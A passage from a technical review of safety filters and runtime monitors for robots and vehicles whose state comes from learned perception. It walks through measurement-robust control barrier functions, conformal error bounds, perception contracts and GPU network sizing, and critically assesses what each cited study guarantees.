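A real car controls its acceleration, which does not change the gap immediately. For h = d − 5, the effect b would be zero, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Designers therefore include the closing speed v in the barrier function. Setting h = d − 5 − v gives the same speed limit as before, and braking raises h at once.

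### From an error bound to a margin

If the estimated gap is 9 metres but the true gap is 8, the filter allows a speed of 4 metres per second when only 3 is safe. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) derived a stricter condition that is valid for every error up to a known bound η.

The direct approach would be to require the original condition for every state within η of the estimate. There are infinitely many such states, and a program that runs many times per second generally cannot check them all. Dean and colleagues instead assume that a, b and h are Lipschitz continuous, which means that each function changes by at most a constant times the distance between two states. Let these constants be L_a, L_b and L_h. If the true state is within η of the estimate, then

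- a(x) differs from a(x̂) by at most L_a·η,
- κh(x) differs from κh(x̂) by at most κL_h·η,
- b(x)u differs from b(x̂)u by at most L_b|u|·η.

The left side of the original condition can therefore be lower at the true state than at the estimate by at most the sum of these three amounts. It is enough to require

a(x̂) + b(x̂)u + κh(x̂) ≥ (L_a + κL_h + L_b|u|)η.

In the car example, a and b are constant, so L_a and L_b are zero, and L_h is 1 because h changes by one for every metre. The margin is then η. With an estimate of 9 metres and an error of up to 1 metre, the condition is −u + 4 ≥ 1, which lowers the speed limit from 4 to 3, the same limit as for a true gap of 8 metres, the worst case.

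The term with |u| matters when perception error makes the input's effect on safety uncertain. If an obstacle could be on either side of a robot's path, a left turn may take the robot away from the obstacle or toward it, and a sharp turn is riskier than a gentle one. This term turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, a more general type that standard software still solves quickly.

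The same inequality shows how much error the filter can tolerate. If the input is unlimited, a solution exists when η is below |b(x̂)|/L_b, because a strong enough input outweighs the margin. A solution also exists when zero input already meets the stricter condition. Dean and colleagues use these limits to decide where to collect training data. In their model, the error at a state falls with more training examples near it, so they can calculate how many examples each part of the safe set needs. They acknowledge that machine learning theory usually bounds the average error, whereas their proof needs a bound at every state. The proof also assumes that one measurement determines the whole state, but a single image does not show how fast a car is moving.

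### The Segway test

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that needs constant control to stay upright. The Segway's safe set limits combinations of pitch angle and pitch rate, for the same reason that the car's barrier function has to include speed. In one test, every pitch measurement was wrong by a constant 0.2 in the simulation's units. From the same starting state, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside.

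In the other test, a virtual camera captured 15 images of the Segway per second. A kernel regression, which is simpler than a neural network, estimated position and pitch from the images after training on 800 examples. With η set to 0.2, again only the robust filter kept the Segway safe.

However, this experiment only illustrates the proven theorem. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

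### A bound from conformal prediction

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, obtain η from data. They place a grid of points over the system's operating states and simulate many noisy measurements at each point. Conformal prediction turns the network's errors at each point into a threshold for that point. The bound η is the largest threshold plus an allowance for the states between grid points, which depends on how quickly the measurements and the network's output can change. Because each grid point is calibrated separately, small errors at some points do not lower the thresholds at points where errors are large. The drawback is that the method needs repeated measurements of any chosen state, which usually requires a simulator.

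The controller keeps each input constant until the next measurement, and the car moves in the meantime. Yang and colleagues therefore replace η in the filter with a larger number, Δ. If the car's top speed is F, the distance between its true state and the last estimate stays below Δ for

(Δ − η)/F seconds,

after which the controller needs a new measurement. A larger Δ allows longer intervals but makes the filter more cautious. If each estimate is within η with probability 1 − α, the car stays safe during one interval with at least that probability. Over m intervals, the probability is at least (1 − α)^m, provided that the noise in each measurement is independent of earlier noise.

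The researchers tested the method on a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, in a corridor 1.5 metres wide with a bend. A network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 lidar distances with heavily skewed noise. For 75 per cent coverage, η was 0.34, and the researchers chose Δ = 0.35. A margin of 0.35 metres at each wall left only the middle 0.8 metres of the corridor for the estimated position. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds each, compared with 16 of 100 with an ordinary filter.

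The proof guarantees almost nothing for a whole run. At a top speed of 1.4 metres per second, these settings require a new measurement about every 7 milliseconds, or roughly 4,000 in 30 seconds. The guaranteed probability of safety is 75 per cent for one interval and below 6 per cent for ten intervals. To guarantee 99 per cent for the whole run, the researchers would need more than 400,000 calibration measurements at every grid point. The observed rate of safety is much higher than the guaranteed one because most errors above η do no harm. An error endangers the car only if the car is close to a wall and the error makes that wall seem further away.

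### What a fixed margin costs

A fixed margin is based on the largest error found in any state but applies to every state. In the car example with η = 1, the filter stops the car when the estimated gap is 6 metres. If the estimate is exact, the car stops a metre earlier than necessary, and if the estimate is a metre too short, the car stops when the true gap is 7 metres.

Sometimes no permitted input meets the condition. Suppose the true gap is 5.5 metres and the estimate is 4.5. The filter then requires u ≤ −1.5, so the car would have to reverse at 1.5 metres per second or faster, although standing still would be safe. If the car can only drive forward or stop, the program has no solution. Engineers often add a slack variable, which relaxes the condition but carries a large penalty in the objective. This guarantees a solution, but the safety proof does not apply when the slack is nonzero.

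According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, some systems have an ordinary control barrier function but no measurement-robust one. The paper proposes a margin of a different form,

γ₁|b(x̂)| + γ₂b(x̂)²,

which does not contain η. The reasoning is that a wrong estimate does harm only through the wrong input it produces. If the input is wrong by up to w, the rate of change of h is wrong by at most |b|w, so the first term covers any w up to γ₁. With larger errors the system may leave the safe set, but it stays within a larger set whose size the proof gives. In the car example, if the margin allows for one metre of error and the estimate is two metres too long, the gap can shrink towards 4 metres but not below.

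If the input is unlimited, this margin never rules out every solution, because b and the margin are both zero where the input has no effect, and a strong enough input can overcome the margin everywhere else. Designers must still choose γ₁ and γ₂. Low values allow the system to leave the original safe set, and high values slow it down.

### Margins that follow the current uncertainty

Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, choose the two constants again at every step. Their tracked robot locates itself by visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation. The odometry program, which is not a neural network, reports the uncertainty of its estimate, and the researchers use its 95 per cent confidence region as the error bound. The controller samples 100 possible states from this region and computes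 the filter's output for each. The spread of these outputs shows how wrong the control input could be. A search then finds the constants that enlarge the safe set least, which takes 13 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

The robot had to follow a winding path past two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. With the adaptive constants, it stayed safe and deviated from the path for 16.6 seconds. With fixed constants, it also stayed safe but deviated for 35.8 seconds. With both constants at zero, it fell off the platform after 24 seconds.

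Another version increased the margin near the boundary but did not depend on the error bound. It was safe in simulation, where the bound was constant, but broke the safety limit on the real robot, whose uncertainty changed over time. This is good evidence that a margin should depend on the current error bound as well as the distance to danger, although the experiment gives no failure rate. The theorem also assumes that the error bound is always correct, but a 95 per cent region is not, and 100 samples may miss the worst state.

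*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) addresses sensor data that differ from the training data. It computes an uncertainty score for each input, either from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks or with SCOD, which uses one network to estimate how far the input lies from the training data. On calibration data similar to the training data, the method discards inputs with unusually high or low scores, divides each remaining error by its score, and keeps the largest ratio. During use, the error bound is this ratio times the current score, so the bound grows when the input looks unfamiliar. The calculation resembles conformal prediction but does not guarantee coverage, because unfamiliar inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

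In one simulation, a network learned to use lidar data to locate round obstacles with radii of up to half a metre. The researchers then tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres, in 1,000 runs for each filter.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

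The ensemble's score rose so much for the new shapes that the car usually stopped. SCOD did much better, but its success depended on discarding the unusual calibration inputs. Without that step, the car reached the goal in only 28.3 per cent of runs.

The SCOD margin also contained the true distance to the obstacle only 21 per cent of the time and the true angle 54 per cent of the time. The measurement-robust theorem requires the bound to always hold, so it cannot explain the absence of collisions in these simulations or guarantee that the method is safe in general.

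In another simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera in fog-like conditions. Collisions fell from 97 of 100 runs to none with either score. The planned inputs steered the robot towards the obstacle, and there was no goal to reach, so a robot that stopped would also have counted as safe.

### Different margins in different places

Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, set the margin according to a robot's position relative to its leader, another robot that it must keep within its camera's field of view. Perception errors are much larger when the leader is near the edge of the image. They divide the estimated states into three regions by distance from the edge and calibrate each region on the largest error of each run, much as Geng and colleagues did for reachable sets. They permit a failure probability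 of 1 per cent near the edge, 10 per cent further in and 45 per cent in the middle, where an error is unlikely to make the robot lose sight of its leader. The margin changes gradually between regions.

The researchers calibrated the margins on 450 simulated runs and compared four controllers in 100 further runs each.

| Margin | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Middle-region margin everywhere | 23% |
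| Edge-region margin everywhere | 73% |
| Margin by region | 95% |

The large margin failed mainly because the program often had no solution, even in easy positions. A fixed worst-case margin was far better than no margin, but it caused many failures itself.

The proved probability of success is only 44 per cent, which is 100 minus the three permitted failure rates, and even that figure seems doubtful. The proof assumes that the calibration runs come from the same closed loop as the later ones, but adding the new margins changes how the robot moves. The proof also seems to treat the state estimate as if it followed the robots' equations of motion, but in this system the estimate jumps because the network chooses the leader's angle from 21 fixed values.

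*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a method intended to ensure that the program always has a solution. The simulated robot knows its own position but sees obstacles through a noisy depth sensor. Another program fits an ellipse around the measured points of each obstacle. Conformal prediction on 5,000 examples showed that the ellipse must be 16 per cent larger along each axis to contain all the true points with 95 per cent probability.

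The controller has two kinds of barrier function. One keeps the robot away from the enlarged ellipses. The other keeps the set of permitted inputs above a minimum size, measured by the largest ellipse that fits inside it. To evaluate either function, the controller solves a small optimisation problem. These problems are differentiable, meaning that the controller can calculate how their solutions change as the robot moves, which the barrier condition requires.

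The robot succeeded in 96.1 per cent of trials, compared with 90.7 per cent without the enlarged ellipses and 94.6 per cent without the second barrier function. Dong and colleagues report only "multiple trials", so it is hard to tell whether the second barrier function made a real difference. The proof of 95 per cent coverage applies to one obstacle in one measurement. With five obstacles, the union bound guarantees only 75 per cent joint coverage. The safety theorem also requires the slack in the second condition to stay below a limit, so a solution is not guaranteed to exist in every situation.

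### Learned margins

A controller can also avoid the loose Lipschitz margin by searching the possible states directly for the worst case, but this can leave a robot unable to choose which way to turn. Suppose the robot drives straight at a pillar and its error bound includes positions to the left and right of the pillar's centre. Some of these states call for a left turn and others for a right turn, so the robot slows down or stops.

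Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, search for the worst case only in the part of the condition that does not depend on the input:

min over s of [a(s) + κh(s)] + b(x̂)u ≥ 0,

where s ranges over all states within the error bound. The effect of the input, b, comes from the estimate alone, so the robot picks a side. This can be the wrong choice if the input has a different effect at the true state. After choosing an input, the program can therefore compute the worst effect of that input over all possible states. If the condition has enough room to absorb the difference, the input is proved safe for the true state. If not, there is no guarantee for that step.

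A second version replaces the search with a small neural network that computes a margin from the estimate and the error bound. The network first learns to imitate the worst-case search. Further training on simulated runs then penalises collisions, changes to the planned input and large margins. This version has no formal guarantee, because the network could output too small a margin.

They compared several filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per filter at an error level of 0.3, which exceeds the obstacle's radius.

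| Filter | Unsafe runs | Ran out of time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive constants of Daş and colleagues | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Worst case of the whole condition | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case of the input-free part | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The adaptive constants, which had worked on the tracked robot, helped little here. No runs with them were unsafe at an error level of 0.1, which agrees with the theory behind them, since it guarantees that the system stays in the original safe set only while the error is small. The filter that uses the worst case of the whole condition was safe and reached the goal only slightly more slowly, so its main drawback on this task is computing time.

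Rober and colleagues also tested the learned margin on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which had to walk past two obstacles at known positions. The robot estimated its position from its leg movements and inertial sensors, without a camera, and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the learned margin and in seven of ten with an ordinary filter.

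After ten safe runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary filter about one time in ten. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence for the learned margin. The real-robot test also depended on an error bound that the researchers had set to cover both the drift seen in earlier runs and the error they added themselves.

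## Deriving the perception error a system can tolerate

The filters and planners above start from an error bound and derive what the controller can guarantee. Engineers can instead start from the safety requirement, calculate how much perception error the controller can tolerate at each state, and test whether the network stays within that limit. The requirement is usually the easier starting point because nobody can define a lane marking in terms of pixel values, but "the car must not leave its lane" is a simple condition on the state.

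The car-following study with twin networks used a single limit for all states, a distance error of 0.14. This is stricter than necessary because the tolerable error varies from state to state.

### Perception contracts

Take the lane-keeping car again, with a gain of 0.6, disturbances of up to 0.05 metres and one metre of room on each side. Its next position is x − 0.6x̂ + w, so it stays in the lane if

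−0.95 ≤ x − 0.6x̂ ≤ 0.95.

In the middle of the lane, where x = 0, the estimate may be wrong by up to 1.58 metres in either direction. At the edge, where x = 1, any estimate between 0.08 and 3.25 metres is acceptable, so the network may overestimate the offset by up to 2.25 metres but underestimate it by only 0.92. The limit on underestimates is tighter because they make the car steer back too little. A fixed error bound would have to be 0.92 metres everywhere.

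A perception contract records these limits. It is a function M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. For the car at the edge, M(1) is the interval from 0.08 to 3.25. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* defines a contract by two conditions, where R is a set of safe states:

- Correctness: from any state x in R, every estimate in M(x) leads to a next state that is also in R.
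- Conformance: for any state x in R, and in all the weather and lighting under consideration, the network's estimate lies in M(x).

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in R never leaves it. A program can prove correctness without analysing the network, because correctness depends only on the controller and the equations of motion. Engineers can usually only test conformance, since it depends on the network and the real world.

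### Building a contract from data

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) constructs such contracts for two simulated vehicles. It divides the states into cells and processes each cell in four steps.

1. They run the perception network on labelled images and fit a linear function that predicts its average estimate from the true value. This captures any bias in the cell.
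2. An optimiser searches all states in the cell for the estimate closest to this average that would break the safety requirement. The distance to it, less a small allowance for the optimiser's own error, is the safe radius. The contract permits every estimate within that radius of the average.
3. CBMC, a program that checks C code, confirms that the controller's code meets the requirement for every permitted estimate. This catches differences between the equations and the code that implements them.
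4. They run the network on new images and count how many of its estimates fall within the safe radius.

Bias uses up part of the tolerance. In the example above, suppose a cell covers offsets from 0.9 to 1 metre. The safe radius is 0.92 metres if the network's estimates are right on average, but falls to 0.62 metres if they are on average 0.3 metres too small.

The first vehicle is a small electric car that drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane four metres wide. LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network, finds the lane markings in 512 × 256 pixel images. The software uses these markings to calculate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. The contract covers distances of up to 1.2 metres and angles of up to 15 degrees, divided into 40, 80 or 160 cells. The test images show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Computing the contract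 took 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

With 160 cells, the conformance rate exceeded 90 per cent in several cells. Smaller cells gave higher rates because a linear function fits a small cell better and the radius does not have to allow for the worst state in a large cell. The rates also rose when all test images showed the two-lane road, because the network's estimates then varied less.

Conformance was close to zero around the centre of the lane, where the car is safest, because Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's tracking error, which combines distance and angle, never grow from one step to the next. This is stricter than requiring the car to stay in its lane. In the lane-keeping example without disturbances, it permits estimates from 0 to 3.33 times the true offset x. That interval is wide at an offset of one metre, but at one centimetre it runs only from 0 to 3.3 centimetres, and no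 camera network is that accurate.

The researchers then tried a looser requirement, that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit of 1.27. The low rates disappeared around the centre but remained in the two corners of the map where the car is far from the centre and heading further away, which are the dangerous states. The choice of requirement therefore matters as much as the network, because an overly strict requirement makes good perception look inadequate.

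The second vehicle is a robot that drives between rows of crops. It hits the plants if it strays more than 0.38 metres from the middle, and its network becomes highly inaccurate at angles above 30 degrees. The contract covers offsets of up to 0.228 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees, divided into 25, 100 or 400 cells, with images of maize at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Much as with the first vehicle, conformance rose with smaller cells and was low in the dangerous corners and along a band through the centre. The robot's tracking error is zero along a line of states where the offset and angle cancel out, so the strict requirement leaves no tolerance on that line.

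### What a conformance rate establishes

The vehicle provably meets the requirement as long as every estimate is in the permitted set, but how often that happens has to be estimated from samples. Hsieh and colleagues used at least 300 images per cell. A standard inequality then gives 90 per cent confidence that the true conformance rate in a cell is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured rate. This confidence applies to each cell separately, and a bound that held in all 160 cells at once with the same confidence would need a margin of about 11 points.

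The researchers warn against reading the conformance rate as a probability of safety. They sampled test states and conditions evenly, but a real car encounters some far more often than others. The car also needs a new estimate every 0.1 seconds, so a conformance rate of 90 per cent would mean about one estimate per second outside the permitted set. Most of these would do no harm, because the set is a circle around the average estimate that leaves out many harmless estimates, and because a tracking error that grows for one step rarely takes the car out of its lane. The map of conformance rates is most useful for finding the states and conditions where the network needs improvement.

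### Designing the controller around the measured error

If the network breaks the contract, engineers can improve the network or change the controller. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) do both in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, and they collect new perception data only where the controller needs it.

The method first fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, to predict the perception error from the state estimate. Adding the predicted error to the estimate corrects the bias, and the uncertainty defines an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95 per cent probability.

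Next, they train two small neural networks together, a controller and a barrier function. The controller receives the centre of the ellipsoid. Training penalises the pair whenever the barrier condition fails for any sampled state inside the ellipsoid. Dean and colleagues avoided this direct check because they considered it too slow. Sun and colleagues do it during training, on 10,000 estimates with 32 possible true states each, so it takes no time on the road.

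For some estimates, the ellipsoid is so large that no single input works for every state in it. The program then runs the perception system on more states near these estimates, refits the Gaussian process and trains again, for up to six rounds. It collects no further samples far from the boundary of the safe set, where a rough estimate is enough. If the training still fails, the program lists the estimates that caused the failure so that engineers can see where to improve the network.

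The researchers tested the method on a simple vehicle model and a pole balanced on a cart, both with artificial errors, and on camera-based lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. They started each run from a state in which the system would become unsafe within one second without control. Controllers that used the raw estimates as if they were exact left the safe set in 58, 85 and 61 per cent of runs on the three systems. The new controllers left it much less often, and targeted sampling needed fewer samples than evenly spread sampling to reach the same level of safety.

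The word "certifiably" in the title overstates what the method guarantees. The safety theorem requires the ellipsoid to contain the true state every time, but it has only a 95 per cent probability of doing so at each state. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for whole trajectories would need further theory. Training also checks the barrier condition only at sampled points, so the condition remains unproved at the states between them. The model assumes that the estimate depends only on the vehicle's state, so it does not account for fog or darkness.

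### Correcting the estimate at run time

A contract says which estimates are acceptable at a given true state, but a moving car does not know its true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore inverts the contract. For an estimate y, the preimage is the set of all states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}.

The program picks the riskiest state in the preimage that is still in R and passes it to the controller. For example, if the estimated gap is 25 metres and the preimage runs from 21 to 27 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 21 metres. This requires no changes to the network or the controller.

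The safety proof requires the network to conform to the contract, so that the preimage contains the true state. It also requires the measure of risk to be monotone, meaning that any input that is safe for one state is also safe for less risky states. Braking meets this condition, since braking hard enough for a gap of 21 metres is also enough for a gap of 27. Steering can violate it, because a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge are equally at risk but need opposite corrections. If the preimage contains both positions, the state chosen as riskiest can be on the opposite side of the lane from the car.

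The researchers tested the correction in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. One network detects the vehicle and LaneNet detects the lane. They approximated the preimage with a Bayesian neural network trained on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from 20 kinds of weather. Three roads, six weather settings and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios.

With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the networks alone, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, which had varying fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. Drives with the correction took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe simply by driving very slowly.

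In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was at times outside the computed preimage. The results also depended strongly on the controller. With the correction, a controller based on simple steering geometry was safe in all 15 scenarios with fog and rain. The Stanley controller, which steers by the car's offset and angle, was safe in 12, and pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the road, was safe in only six. All three used the same networks on the same roads and in the same weather, so changing the controller may make a system safe when better perception is not available.

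On test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, a drive would include many moments when the theorem does not apply, so the theorem alone cannot explain the 33 successes. The study is good evidence that caution in proportion to uncertainty helps in fog and rain, but it reports one result per scenario and no failure rates, so it does not show how often the corrected car would crash.

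### Spending computing power where safety needs it

Tolerable error can also guide the choice of networks. A car often runs several perception networks on one graphics processing unit (GPU), and engineers can partition many types of GPU so that each network has its own share. A larger share allows a larger and usually more accurate network. Developers tend to judge each network by its own accuracy. Chen, Song and colleagues criticise the usual methods of pruning, which removes parts of a network to save computation, for similarly ignoring the behaviour of the whole system.

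*GPU Partitioning & Neural Architecture Sizing for Safety-Driven Sensing in Autonomous Systems* (Xu, Hobbs et al., 2024) treats the choice of networks as an optimisation problem. A separate network estimates each of the system's p state variables. There are n networks to choose from, and network j has a cost cⱼ and an error bound εⱼ. The task is to find the assignment of networks to variables that minimises the maximum diameter of the reachable sets while keeping the total cost within a budget C. The reachable-set recursion described earlier gives the diameter for each assignment.

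With n networks and p variables, there are nᵖ possible assignments, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Eight networks and ten variables give 1.1 billion assignments, which would take 34 years to try at one second each. Xu, Hobbs and colleagues propose three shortcuts.

The dynamic programming heuristic starts with the lowest-cost network for every variable. It then tries upgrading each variable's network by one level, one variable at a time. From the assignment (2, 3, 3), for example, it tries (3, 3, 3), (2, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 4). It discards an assignment if another has both a lower cost and a smaller diameter, then repeats these steps with the rest. The method does not guarantee the best result, because a discarded assignment might have led to a better one after further upgrades.

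The greedy heuristic also starts with the cheapest networks but follows a single path. It upgrades the network for one variable at a time, cycling through the variables in a fixed order that begins with the one to which the system is most sensitive, until every variable has the most expensive network. This takes only p(n − 1) + 1 assignments, or 71 for the system with ten variables. It never reaches very unequal assignments, because no variable can be more than one upgrade ahead of another.

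The third shortcut calculates a sensitivity Sᵢ for each variable, then chooses a network for each variable, within the budget, to minimise the sum of Sᵢ times the chosen network's error bound. It needs one reachable-set calculation for each budget.

These methods were compared on a numerical model with five state variables. The costs and errors came from EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers of increasing size. An assignment is optimal here if no other has both a lower cost and a smaller diameter.

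| Method | Assignments tried, 5 networks | Time | Optimal assignments found | Assignments tried, 8 networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 3,125 | 411 s | 50 of 50 | 32,768 | 4,685 s |
| Dynamic programming | 268 | 41.4 s | 49 | 414 | 64.5 s |
| Greedy | 21 | 3.5 s | 7 | 36 | 6.0 s |
| Sensitivity, 40 budgets | 40 | 5.8 s | 11 | 40 | 6.5 s |

Dynamic programming found almost every optimal assignment in a tenth of the time or less. The greedy method found few of them, but all its assignments were very close to optimal. On average they were better than those of the sensitivity method. The sensitivity method is most useful when the budget is already fixed.

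In this test, all the diameters lay roughly between 21 and 22.5, so using the best networks for every variable shrank the reachable set by less than a tenth. Even so, some assignments let one variable cross its safety limit and others did not. The error values were only a stand-in, derived from how often EfficientNet classifies photographs correctly.

A second test used six versions, trained on street images, of Dist-YOLO, a network that detects objects and estimates their distance. The smallest needs 9.8 billion operations per image and has an average distance error of 42.5 per cent, while the largest needs 205 billion and has an error of 21.1 per cent. Dynamic programming again found nearly all the optimal assignments, and the greedy method came close. But the diameters were in the thousands, which suggests that the system was no longer under control with any of these networks. In such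 a case, the designer should look for better networks or another controller rather than a better way to divide the GPU. The distance errors are also averages, not bounds, so the true state can lie outside the computed sets.

### Which variable should get the best network

In the equation x[k+1] = (A + BK)x[k] + BKe[k], the matrix BK multiplies each component of the error e[k] by a different column, so an error in one variable may move the system much more than an equal error in another.

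In the car-following example, the safer controller was u = 0.25x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the gap minus the desired gap and x₂ is the relative speed. An error of one metre in the gap changes the acceleration by 0.25 metres per second squared, and an error of one metre per second in the speed changes it by 1. Suppose one network has errors of up to 0.5 and another has errors of up to 2, in the units of whichever variable they estimate. If the more accurate network estimates the speed, the acceleration is wrong by at most 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. If it estimates the gap instead, the system needs the same resources, but the acceleration may be wrong by as much as 0.25 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.125.

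In general, if the first variable's sensitivity S₁ is larger than the second's, S₂, using the network with the smaller error bound for the first variable rather than the second lowers the weighted sum of errors by (S₁ − S₂)(ε_large − ε_small), which is always positive. To find the sensitivities, Xu, Hobbs and colleagues use the largest singular value of A + BK, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a set of states in one step. A variable's sensitivity is the rate at which this factor rises with a small fractional error in the estimate of that variable.

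Zhu, Li and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car in *Safety-Driven DNN Sizing for Vehicular CPS*. Three networks use lidar data to estimate the width of the track, the car's distance from the wall and its orientation. The sensitivities are 5.62 for both width and distance and 5.28 for orientation, so width and distance should get the larger networks. The researchers started the car from 21 positions and measured its average deviation from the path it would take with perfect perception. Each row of the table compares three assignments of the same total size, each of which gives one variable a larger network than the other two.

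| Total size | Larger network for width | Larger network for distance | Larger network for orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 kB | 0.0582 | 0.0839 | 0.0863 |
| 240 kB | 0.0625 | 0.0716 | 0.0746 |
| 114 kB | 0.0531 | 0.0919 | 0.1494 |

Orientation was the worst choice in every row, as predicted. The best assignment of 114 kB also beat every assignment of 240 kB or 324 kB, so dividing computing power well can matter more than the total.

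But sensitivity probably explains only a small part of these differences. The three sensitivities are within about 6 per cent of each other, while the deviations in the bottom row differ almost threefold. Width and distance have the same sensitivity, yet the larger network was always more useful for width. A simpler explanation is that some networks gain more from size than others. Going from 24 kB to 66 kB cut the mean squared error by 72 per cent for width and 74 per cent for distance, but by only 18 per cent for orientation. The width network also started with by far the largest error.

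The most sensitive variable should get the most accurate network when the same networks, with the same errors, are available for every variable. Otherwise, engineers should compare how much each upgrade reduces the product of sensitivity and error, relative to its cost.

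## Detecting when an error bound no longer holds

An error bound obtained from data can fail when the weather, the surroundings or the controller changes. Driving systems that perform well in normal conditions become unsafe in unpredictable ways in bad weather or when a sensor fails, according to *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (Delcore, 2026). A runtime monitor checks the system while it runs and triggers a fallback, such as braking, when the bound or another assumption seems to fail.

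### Why a network can stay confident

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever the network's own uncertainty is high, so it misses errors the network makes with low uncertainty. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model (a network that predicts what a robot's sensors will show after each action) on 1,500 simulated drives of a small car. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The members of an ensemble trained to predict the car's motion had all learned the old speed, so they disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

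Comparing each prediction with the next real image gave a much better signal. The difference rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, early enough for a fallback to steer it away.

A world model can also make an unfamiliar situation look familiar. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, simulated a car entering a dangerous area that was missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. In a similar test, the monitor classified 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe when its detector examined only the predicted state. Examining the action as well reduced this to 13 per cent.

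### Unusual images and dangerous errors

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs that differ from the training data, but such inputs are not always dangerous. For example, a roadside advertisement may look like nothing in the training data and have no effect on the estimated gap.

Even a real perception error may not affect safety. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a missed parked car far from the planned path with a missed pedestrian on it. A car that braked for both kinds of error would stop far too often.

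Images that look ordinary can also be dangerous. If a camera's images arrive late, each one looks normal but shows where things used to be. Familiar objects can also form an unfamiliar hazard. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has encountered people and ladders but never a person standing on a ladder, and could injure that person.

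Their program compares a text description of the scene with about ten anticipated kinds of hazard, such as "near human". It uses an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best embedding model missed 18 per cent of hazards and raised false alarms for 2 per cent of safe scenes, while the other two missed 41 and 49 per cent of hazards. The model that did best on the robot data had missed the most hazards in an earlier test on synthetic driving scenes, so a good result in one setting is only weak evidence that a monitor will work in another.

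### The parts of a monitor

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains that tolerating faults requires detecting errors and recovering from them. The monitor that Seo and colleagues built for a robot arm does both by repeating four steps.

1. It reads the camera images, the arm's own position and the action that the controller proposes.
2. The world model predicts the result of that action. An ensemble estimates the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction, u.
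3. Another network computes a safety value, V, the smallest safety margin that the arm would reach from there even if it acted as safely as possible. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable. During training, any prediction with u above a threshold ε counts as a failure.
4. If V is above a small threshold δ, the arm carries out the proposed action. Otherwise a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest V.

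In theory, δ could be zero. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that engineers often set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays.

Choosing ε means trading missed failures against false alarms. Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, then raised and lowered it. In a simulated driving test, the monitor's mistakes changed as follows.

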